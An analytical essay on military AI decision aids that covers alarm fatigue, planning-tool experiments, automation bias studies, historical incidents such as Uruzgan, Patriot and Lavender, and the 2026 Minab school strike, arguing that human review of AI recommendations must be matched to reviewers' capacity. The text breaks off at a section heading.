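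In a 1995 laboratory experiment, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. If reviewers did the same with the 590 alerts and could not tell which were real, they would respond to about 15 of the 95 genuine threats.

Target reviewers may do better than nurses, who hear alarms while caring for patients, because checking alerts is a reviewer's main job. They may also do better than Bliss's participants, who were students with nothing at stake. There seems to be little public evidence on alarm fatigue among users of military AI, although armed forces could measure it fairly easily by recording how long reviewers spend on each alert and how often they dismiss real ones.

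### The Uruzgan air strike

The best-known military case of alleged information overload predates LLMs. On 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops were operating in the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, while three vehicles drove through the surrounding countryside. The ground commander could not see the vehicles, but a Predator drone crew in Nevada and analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched them on video. An AC-130 crew also watched from overhead for part of the time. The Americans tracked the convoy for more than four hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). Helicopters then fired on it. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, and U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

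The official inquiry, led by Major General Timothy McHale, called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). McHale found that the crew had ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. Command posts in Afghanistan had failed to analyse the situation, so the ground commander never received the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile.

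The command's summary of these findings does not mention overload. Air Force and Army officials gave that explanation to Shanker and Richtel about a year after the strike. The crew had been following the drone's video during dozens of radio and instant-message exchanges. The officials said the team had solid reports of children but did not focus on them enough amid all the other data. A senior officer briefed on the inquiry thought the deaths could have been avoided "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

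The transcripts and testimony in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay on the strike, support this only in part. At 5.36 that morning the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The crew read these typed messages aloud and disputed them. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. The pilot then told the air controller with the ground unit about "two possible children", although the screeners had not written "possible".

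At about 7.10 the lead screener typed that the vehicles were too far from the troops to be outflanking them. The crew replied to that message as well, but her assessment never reached the controller. The pilot later told investigators that he had made the safest calls for the soldiers on the ground.

The crew answered these warnings, so it had not simply lost them among other messages. It already believed that the convoy was hostile and interpreted new information to fit that belief. It even took a stop for morning prayers as a sign of the Taliban. Fewer messages might have given the crew more time to reconsider, but they would not have removed the belief.

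Overload explains even less at the special forces command post in Kandahar. The officer on night duty usually followed eight to ten operations at once, but this operation was the main one that night. He had been in the job for three weeks with little training, and he saw no need to wake his seniors. The command post's log has no entries for two hours. In the morning a colonel at a higher headquarters rang without waiting for a briefing, and the officer who took the call understood that the colonel wanted a strike.

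The U.S. Air Force (2010) listed problems with communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making, and these fit the evidence better than overload alone. The number of simultaneous conversations probably did make it harder for the crew to weigh the reports of children. But an AI summary of the chat would have helped only if it had preserved the screeners' disagreement and gone directly to the ground commander.

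### Whether AI reduces the load

People argue that AI cures overload because software can look at material that nobody would otherwise have time to see. Maven does much of the tedious counting of vehicles and people in imagery, and US Central Command's deployment drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads that command, said such tools help leaders "cut through the noise" (quoted in Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Combining sources on one map also saves analysts from switching between screens, which should reduce interruptions as well as the volume of information.

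The same software can produce options much faster than people can read them. The US Air Force has measured this in its DASH experiments, which compare military planners with AI tools on planning problems. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools for the second experiment, a weapon-matching test called DASH-2. Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools answered in under ten seconds and gave 30 times more options than people working alone. Two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

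That is about 300 solutions per problem. A planner who spent only three minutes on each solution would need 300 hours to read what one supplier produced in that hour. Many of the solutions may have been small variations on each other. If so, she could skip most of them, but she would first have to work out which ones.

Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. Of 6,000 solutions, 1,800 would be invalid at 70 per cent and 600 at 90 per cent. Major General Claude's figures for the same experiment, ten options against three, imply a much smaller increase than Henley's, though the two accounts may count different things. Claude was also more cautious in The War Zone, concluding that people will have to check whether options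 are viable "for the foreseeable future".

In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian operators worked on broader plans, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best one reached 97 per cent, Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The organisers observed no hallucinations.

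Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and used unclassified approximations of real data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which the people often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and proposing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

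The experiment is still good evidence that software can help people who have too much to read, and a planner who cannot keep track of 20 pages of information has good reason to use it. But a high percentage of valid options does not by itself make checking manageable. Three human options at 48 per cent include one or two bad ones, while 300 machine options at 97 per cent include nine, and someone has to check all 300 to find them. Even if every option were valid, the planner would still have to choose between a fast strike that uses scarce fuel and a slower one that risks more aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on operators' workload during the second experiment, and publishing those figures would help more than another count of options.

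Routine writing has the same problem. In Michael's example, producing a report to Congress faster saves the writers time, but it saves readers time only if the report is also shorter or clearer. If reports become easier to write, offices will probably write more of them. A summary helps readers only if they can trust it without opening the original, and summaries sometimes leave out important conditions.

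The largest claimed staff saving is for Maven, with about 20 people compared with more than 2,000 for the 2003 Iraq cell. The assessment behind that claim describes the 20 as being "in its targeting cell" but says the earlier cell "benefitted from" the larger staff, which may have included people elsewhere who prepared intelligence. If so, the modern figure should also include the analysts and engineers who support Maven from outside the cell, and the saving could still be large but would be less than a hundredfold.

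In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS says was possible before. If each check took half an hour, 20 people working ten hours each could check 400 targets in a day. US forces certainly had more than 20 people, and planners had probably examined many of the targets in advance. The number of reviewers and the time they spent on each target are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the reviewers' workload. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that the campaign produced targets faster than staff could validate them, but it infers this mainly from one mistaken strike.

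### Matching output to the people who check it

Reviewers who are short of time can find more threats with a stricter alert threshold than with a lenient one. Suppose the eight reviewers who can make 160 proper checks a day receive the 590 alerts from the earlier example. If they pick alerts at random, they will find about 26 threats. Now suppose a stricter setting lowers the detector's sensitivity to 80 per cent and raises its specificity to 99 per cent. It produces 179 alerts, of which 80 are real, and the team will find about 72 of those in its 160 checks. The team finds nearly three times as many threats, even though the detector misses 15 more.

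If a proper check took only eight minutes, the team could check all 590 alerts, and the lenient setting would be better because reviewers could see all 95 real threats it flags. The right threshold therefore depends on staffing as well as the detector, and a headquarters should reconsider it when either changes. It also depends on how much harm a missed threat would do. Many false alarms can be acceptable in a missile warning system if taking cover is quick and easy, but the same reasoning does not apply to a list of targets to bomb.

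A cap on output is cruder but easier to enforce. If the tools in the second DASH experiment could offer at most five options per problem, 20 problems would produce 100 options instead of 6,000, and reading each for three minutes would take five hours. The five should differ in something substantial, such as the weapon, route or timing, because five versions of one plan give a commander no real choice. However, the software's ranking then determines which options people never see. An organisation can limit this risk by keeping the discarded options and having someone examine a random sample of them every week. If the samples repeatedly include better options than those shown, the ranking needs to be fixed before the cap can do much good.

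Role-based delivery sends people only what their job requires, which is most useful for reducing irrelevant material and interruptions. The logistics officer should get an immediate alert if the generators she is about to borrow break down, but a change to next month's fuel forecast can wait for a daily digest. But narrow delivery can hide a warning from the person who most needs it. At Uruzgan, the screeners had no direct line to the controller on the ground, so their assessments reached him only if the drone crew chose to pass them on. A sensible rule would be to send any report of possible civilians, and any disagreement about it, to everyone involved in the decision to strike.

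Finally, an organisation can add reviewers. Checking 600 recommendations for 30 minutes each takes 300 hours, or 30 people each working a ten-hour day. It would take 38 people to keep reviewers busy only 80% of the time, so that urgent cases do not wait long. Few commanders who bought AI to save staff will welcome this, but the alternative is to produce fewer recommendations or openly accept shorter checks.

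New reviewers also need training and a way to report what they find. As the convoy approached Khod, the commander of the Florida team doubled the number of people at every position. More people then watched the video, but they still had to send their conclusions to the drone crew through the same text chat.

Better software can reduce the number of reviewers needed if it shortens each check. For example, a rule could reject any option that uses a weapon with an infrared sensor when the forecast is cloudy, so a planner never has to read it. Such rules catch only the mistakes that somebody has foreseen, so reviewers still need enough time to notice the others.

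## Reliance on automated recommendations

A reviewer who has half an hour for every recommendation can still approve a wrong one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of searching and judging for oneself. Complacency, a closely related problem, means monitoring a system too little because it has usually worked.

Both can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system missed it. If software fails to flag a missile launcher under a net, the analyst may never look at that corner of the image. They can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong cue. An analyst might approve a strike on a water tanker that the software has labelled a launcher, even though a second photograph on her screen clearly shows the tanker.

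People also reject good advice from automated systems, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A planner who once got a bad route from a tool may ignore the good routes it suggests later. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

An analyst can make errors of omission without being careless. The detector in the earlier example left 9,410 of its 10,000 objects unflagged, and only five of those were threats. An analyst who searched them all would find about one threat per 1,900 objects, so she can reasonably spend less effort on them. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead organisations about why people make such errors, and so lead them to choose remedies that do not work.

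### What a human check adds

How much a user adds to a system depends on two rates: the share of wrong outputs she corrects, c, and the share of right outputs she overrides, r. If the system alone is right with probability a, the accuracy of the pair is

accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the user overrides 5 per cent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 outputs, she loses 45 of the 900 correct ones, so she must correct 45 of the 100 errors to match the system's accuracy on its own. If she corrects 50, overall accuracy rises to 90.5 per cent, but if she corrects only 20, it falls to 87.5 per cent.

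The formula assumes that correcting an error produces the right answer, as it does in a choice between "friend" and "enemy". A planner who rejects a bad route may replace it with another bad route, so real pairs could do worse than the formula predicts.

Military policies often promise that a person will check the software's recommendations. That promise means little unless the organisation knows how often the person catches the software's errors and how often they override its correct outputs. Checking also becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as software improves. If a system were right 99 per cent of the time, a user who caught every error but overrode 5 per cent of the correct outputs would lower overall accuracy to about 95 per cent.

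People also tend to catch fewer errors when a system is usually right. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported in a 2016 review that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade raises a system's accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent, but the user, who used to catch half of its errors, now catches a fifth. The combined accuracy of system and user rises from 95 to 96 per cent, when it would have reached 97.5 per cent if the user had still caught half.

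Armed forces may still be right to keep the check, because some errors are much worse than others. The user who catches a fifth of the errors prevents 20 wrong approvals per 1,000 outputs but also rejects 45 correct ones. If a wrong approval kills a family and a wrong rejection delays a strike, preventing the 20 approvals is well worth the 45 rejections. But the user still misses 80 errors, and commanders who describe her as the main protection for civilians should know that.

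Both rates cover only the outputs that reach her, not the options the software has already filtered out. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this problem the "triage trap".

### Experiments in the cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on automation bias, which used a flight simulator to compare people who had a computer to monitor the instruments with people who did not. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. The 80 participants were students, who steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half the participants had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers had told participants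 that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

Students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted them, and all but one student followed at least one.

The aid still improved the overall score. On the 88 events where it was right, students who had it gave about 83 correct responses, against 72 for those without it. On the 12 events where it failed, the figures work out at about six and 12 correct responses. Students with the aid therefore scored 89 out of 100, and the others 84. In the abstract of the 1999 paper, Skitka and colleagues emphasise that the group without the aid did better, which is true of the 12 events where the aid failed but not of the total score.

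The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they thought it gave correct instructions 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Asking users whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check its recommendations.

Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots saw a false engine fire message. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" supporting signs that had never appeared. An officer who describes what he checked before a bad strike may therefore be honest but mistaken,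 so investigators need a log of what he actually opened.

More recent studies show the same pattern. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found that people doing an air traffic control task were more accurate with an aid than without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. Also in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 even among the most experienced. All the participants in these studies were civilians.

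### Experiments on friend and enemy

The largest experiment on a military task also used civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Australia, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, that was attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In some rounds they received no suggestion.

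In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answer, on average, in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

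That is plausible, but the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, which good advice should produce. The models also explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in switching, so an army could not use a quiz about AI to pick reliable reviewers.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a follow-up with participants closer to real officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task, and their results were compared with those of 702 civilians from the nine-country study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong suggestion 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

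Part of the gap might come from skill at the task. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. The two groups were also surveyed three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove this.

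The cadets also paid more attention than the matched civilians to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, while the civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

The study is much less informative about the rejection of good advice. It reports "algorithm aversion" in 44 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45 per cent for civilians, but it probably counts cadets as averse even when they were right from the start and kept their answer. The 516 cadet rounds in the calculation match the expected number of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. The 44 per cent is therefore probably not the share of correct suggestions that cadets refused when they disagreed with the AI.

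Neither aircraft experiment used an LLM. Armed forces have tried LLMs with officers, but mostly to see what the software can do. Trials with staff officers at the US Army War College showed that LLMs were unreliable at calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used one in several planning exercises, according to another article in War on the Rocks. No published experiment seems to measure how often serving officers accept an LLM's wrong advice and how often they reject its right advice.

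One of these trials suggests a sensible way of working. Three staff officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division wrote for the Modern War Institute about a training rotation in which an AI tool drafted their operations orders. The staff talked the plan through first, and the tool wrote its draft from a transcript of the discussion, so they could compare the draft with decisions they had already made. They produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, but that speed doesn't show that they caught the tool's mistakes.

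### Patriot and Aegis

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) recounts that the inquiry found faults in identification logic, procedures and equipment. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

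Patriot can identify and fire on a target automatically, or it can identify the target and leave the decision to fire to an operator. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in the second mode and the operator confirmed the wrong identification.

The Army had prepared its crews badly for that check. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training relied on rote drills that left little room for judgement. The system had also earned a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews learned to react quickly and, according to a later analysis, to trust the system "without question".

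This made some sense against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to think. But according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, in the first 30 days of the 2003 war Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks that they might have had to counter, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Real threats were therefore rare enough for false alarms to outnumber them. Brookings thinks the automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss, so a more sceptical Patriot crew might not have saved it.

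The US Navy's Aegis system has very similar automatic functions, but the Navy trained its crews to rely on their own judgement. Several sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, even when the system is running automatically. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might not be working and advised them to send as many air units as possible to a doubtful contact. It also told them to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short.

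In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The Stanley Center blames the crew for trusting a wrong identification by Aegis, while Kahn and colleagues conclude that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing and that the crew reported a military one descending. The Navy's investigation, which had the ship's recorded data, supports the second account.

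The crew of the Vincennes was under extreme stress and may have misread the display rather than distrusted it. Writers who present the incident as a case of people rejecting good advice therefore go a little too far.

The contrast between the two services is good evidence that training and doctrine can change how people use nearly identical machines. It cannot show which approach is safer, because there were few accidents and the two systems operated in very different conditions. Civilian institutions can develop Patriot-like habits too. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because it trusted a faulty accounting system over the people who ran its branches.

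Newer systems may be harder to supervise than Patriot or Aegis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that Patriot and Aegis follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace an error afterwards. A trained model's errors are harder to predict, and an operator who has learned where it fails may have to relearn its weaknesses after an update.

### Lavender and Gospel

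The most disputed case of reliance on a targeting system comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to search for suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had approved wide use of its lists after a sample check found it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the person was a man.

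If this account is accurate, the check was almost useless, because checking a target's sex would show when the system had mistaken a woman for a male militant but not when it had mistaken a male civilian for one. An error rate of 10 per cent across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, though nobody has independently confirmed either figure and a mark did not necessarily lead to a strike.

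The Israeli military rejected this description and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. In a statement that the Guardian published, it called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it complied with international law and the military's own directives.

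In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues draw on a later Washington Post investigation and judge that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute the way the military used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. They make this judgement in one footnote of a paper on another subject, so it does not settle the dispute.

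Automation bias may not be the only reason analysts approve wrong targets. If commanders knowingly accept that one target in ten may be wrong, analysts who approve such targets are following the rules, and training them to be more sceptical will change little. Both explanations could also hold, with short checks and a permissive rule existing together. The military has not published its review times or the share of recommendations its analysts rejected, so outsiders cannot test either explanation.

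### Fluent answers and fading skills

Many people worry that readers trust LLMs simply because the models write well. Fluent text lacks the clumsy wording that would prompt a reader to be careful with a tired clerk's message. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from an LLM made people more confident in its answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

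Other experiments found weaker effects. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM with conventional planning software. The correctness of the plan affected trust most. The LLM's explanations helped people judge plans but had little effect on their trust. Letting the LLM revise its plan seemed to raise trust without making people significantly better at judging plans. This is a reason for caution, because users may mistake revision for competence. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analysis written by an LLM did not significantly change how accurate people were or how much they relied on a separate AI model.

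The claim about fluent prose is therefore plausible, and there is some evidence for the effect of length, but researchers have not established the claim as a general rule. These studies did not test officers reading intelligence summaries, and officers who know the subject may be less easily swayed.

The evidence that long use of automation erodes skill is stronger, though most of it comes from outside the armed forces. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched off over the Atlantic after the aircraft's speed readings became inconsistent. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. Analysts later worried that automation had left pilots with too little practice flying in difficult conditions, though the many confusing alerts also contributed to the crash.

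Later studies isolate the effect better. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual control had held up fairly well, but that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun to use AI in some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the change and 22.4 per cent of the time after it. Something else may have contributed to the fall, because the study only compared the two periods.

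An intelligence analyst's work is more like those mental tasks than like holding an aircraft level, so it is reasonable to expect some loss of skill. The effect may be worse for recruits, because an officer who has only ever edited a machine's drafts may never learn to write orders. Regular exercises without the tool are an obvious precaution. The US Naval Academy took a similar one in 2015, when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars, years after dropping it in favour of satellite positioning.

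### Testing the remedies

Designers often propose showing how confident the system is in each answer. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that such a display helped people rely on a model more when it was likely to be right, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The display also depends on an accurate confidence score, and a display for the US Air Force's experimental targeting program would have shown a badly inflated one.

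An LLM can reduce overreliance by expressing uncertainty in its answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed them answers from an LLM-based search tool. When the tool's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. This works only if the model expresses doubt about the questions it is likely to get wrong.

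Buyers like AI systems to explain their recommendations, but these explanations have a disappointing record. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and improved the joint performance of person and AI no more than a confidence score did. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study on military AI, which reports that trust varies with the information an interface shows. Greater trust is a benefit only if users do not also trust wrong answers more, but a supplier could easily advertise any increase as a benefit. An explanation is most useful when it gives the user something to check, such as the date of a satellite image.

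Users can also decide before they see the advice. Both aircraft experiments had every participant do this, so they cannot show whether it helps. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several methods of making people think first, including requiring an initial answer. In their study of 199 people, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who first recorded their own view agreed less with an AI, whether or not it was right.

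Greater scepticism can therefore reduce accuracy. Suppose deciding first raises the share of errors a user catches from 20 to 40 per cent, and the share of correct outputs she overrides from 5 to 8 per cent. If the system is 90 per cent accurate, the combined accuracy of user and system falls slightly, from 87.5 to 86.8 per cent. That loss may be acceptable when reviewing proposed targets, but probably not when sorting maintenance requests.

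Deliberately inserting errors addresses a different weakness, people's tendency to miss things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that observers searching for tools in pictures missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans partly for this reason. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that people who had experienced an automated aid's failures in training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, although some still followed its wrong advice.

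An army could measure how often its reviewers accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones by mixing old cases whose answers it knows into their work. This is much safer in exercises than on a live targeting system, where it is dangerous unless the software reliably removes every false target before anyone can act on it.

Adding a second reviewer as a safeguard may not reduce errors. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. However, the second student was also busy with multiplication problems and saw the same prompts as the first, so this was hardly an independent review. A reviewer who works from the original imagery, without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's answer, might do better.

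The rule for combining two reviews also affects both the number of errors caught and the overall score. Suppose two independent reviewers each catch a fifth of the errors and override 5 per cent of the right outputs. If either can reject a recommendation, they catch 36 per cent of the errors, but the overall score falls to 84.8 per cent because they also reject more good advice. If both must agree to reject a recommendation, the score rises to 90.2 per cent, but they catch only 4 per cent of the errors. A headquarters that wants to protect civilians should therefore let either reviewer stop a strike and accept the lower score.

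Whether training helps depends on what it covers. In the same experiment, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Students who learned about errors of omission and commission, and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. None of the training reduced errors of omission. People can check an instruction once they know it may be wrong, but training doesn't show them where to look when the system gives no prompt.

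Making people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If so, a commander cannot produce the same result by ordering analysts to take responsibility.

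## The strike on a school in Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. US forces were attacking a naval base next to the school and targeted the school by mistake. Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings.

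### An old record and a note nobody passed on

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The New York Times found from satellite images that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard, according to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), the Turkish outlet Harici's account of a CNN investigation. The school was also easy to find without satellite images, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

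An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders, according to The Decoder, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

Accounts differ on how explicit the 2019 note was. The Decoder reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site. In Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a US official says that the analyst had apparently identified the building as a school, but that word had not spread far enough among military and intelligence staffs. This matters because a note identifying a school should stop a strike, while one that mentions only a new fence, for example, might just be added to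 a list of records to check.

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on staff typing in updates. MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, is meant to replace it and automate much of that work. (Harici expands the abbreviation as "Mitigation and Analysis Reporting System", apparently by mistake.) The move to MARS is years behind schedule, and GAO criticised long-standing deficiencies as early as 2020. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

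Both MIDB and MARS displayed warnings when a record needed updating before use, according to Harici. The record for the base at Minab was more than ten years old.

The photographs may have been newer than the record. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the military used seven-year-old imagery. An image from about 2019 should already have shown the fence. If both reports are right, the military had a picture of the separated school but never compared it properly with the record. Albergotti's sources make the similar point that a reviewer who looks at one picture sees a walled building beside a naval base, and has to compare it with an older picture to see that the wall and the entrance are new.

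### The rush before the war

As the war approached, analysts did not have time to update all of the thousands of target records that needed it. They began with moving targets that US forces would probably strike early and sites that directly threatened those forces. Harici reports that fixed facilities were a lower priority, so nobody updated the record for the Minab base. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA for years, behind Iran's missiles and countries such as China and North Korea, although President Trump made the navy a main target of the war.

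The base came under attack about an hour after the war began. Analysts had given low priority to a record that the military used almost immediately, which suggests that the people updating records and the people scheduling strikes did not share the same priorities.

Several checks should still have caught the error. The DIA's data labelled the school building as a military target when it reached Central Command, where officers produced the coordinates. The New York Times reports that Central Command's officers are responsible for checking such data, and that intelligence officers are supposed to verify older records against satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Albergotti adds that military lawyers examine the target list and that reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for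 computer-vision software to compare old and new images. His sources did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison for Minab.

An optional procedure called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that no commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Central Command used it. The lawyers and last-minute reviewers may have added little protection, because they presumably read the same record, which described a naval facility.

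A senior officer had to approve each target before it went on a strike list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes despite the warnings in the databases. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets. Cohen reports that the sources directly blamed this decision for the strike on the school. Central Command declined to comment on CNN's report, citing the investigation.

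The number of records that carried a warning is not public. Approving them without a check was reckless if there were only a few dozen, but if there were thousands, a commander may have come to see the warning as a normal part of the screen, as people do with alarms that are mostly false. The warning also gave only the record's age and did not mention a school. Both points affect how much a better-designed warning might have helped, though neither excuses the decision.

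### The strike and its victims

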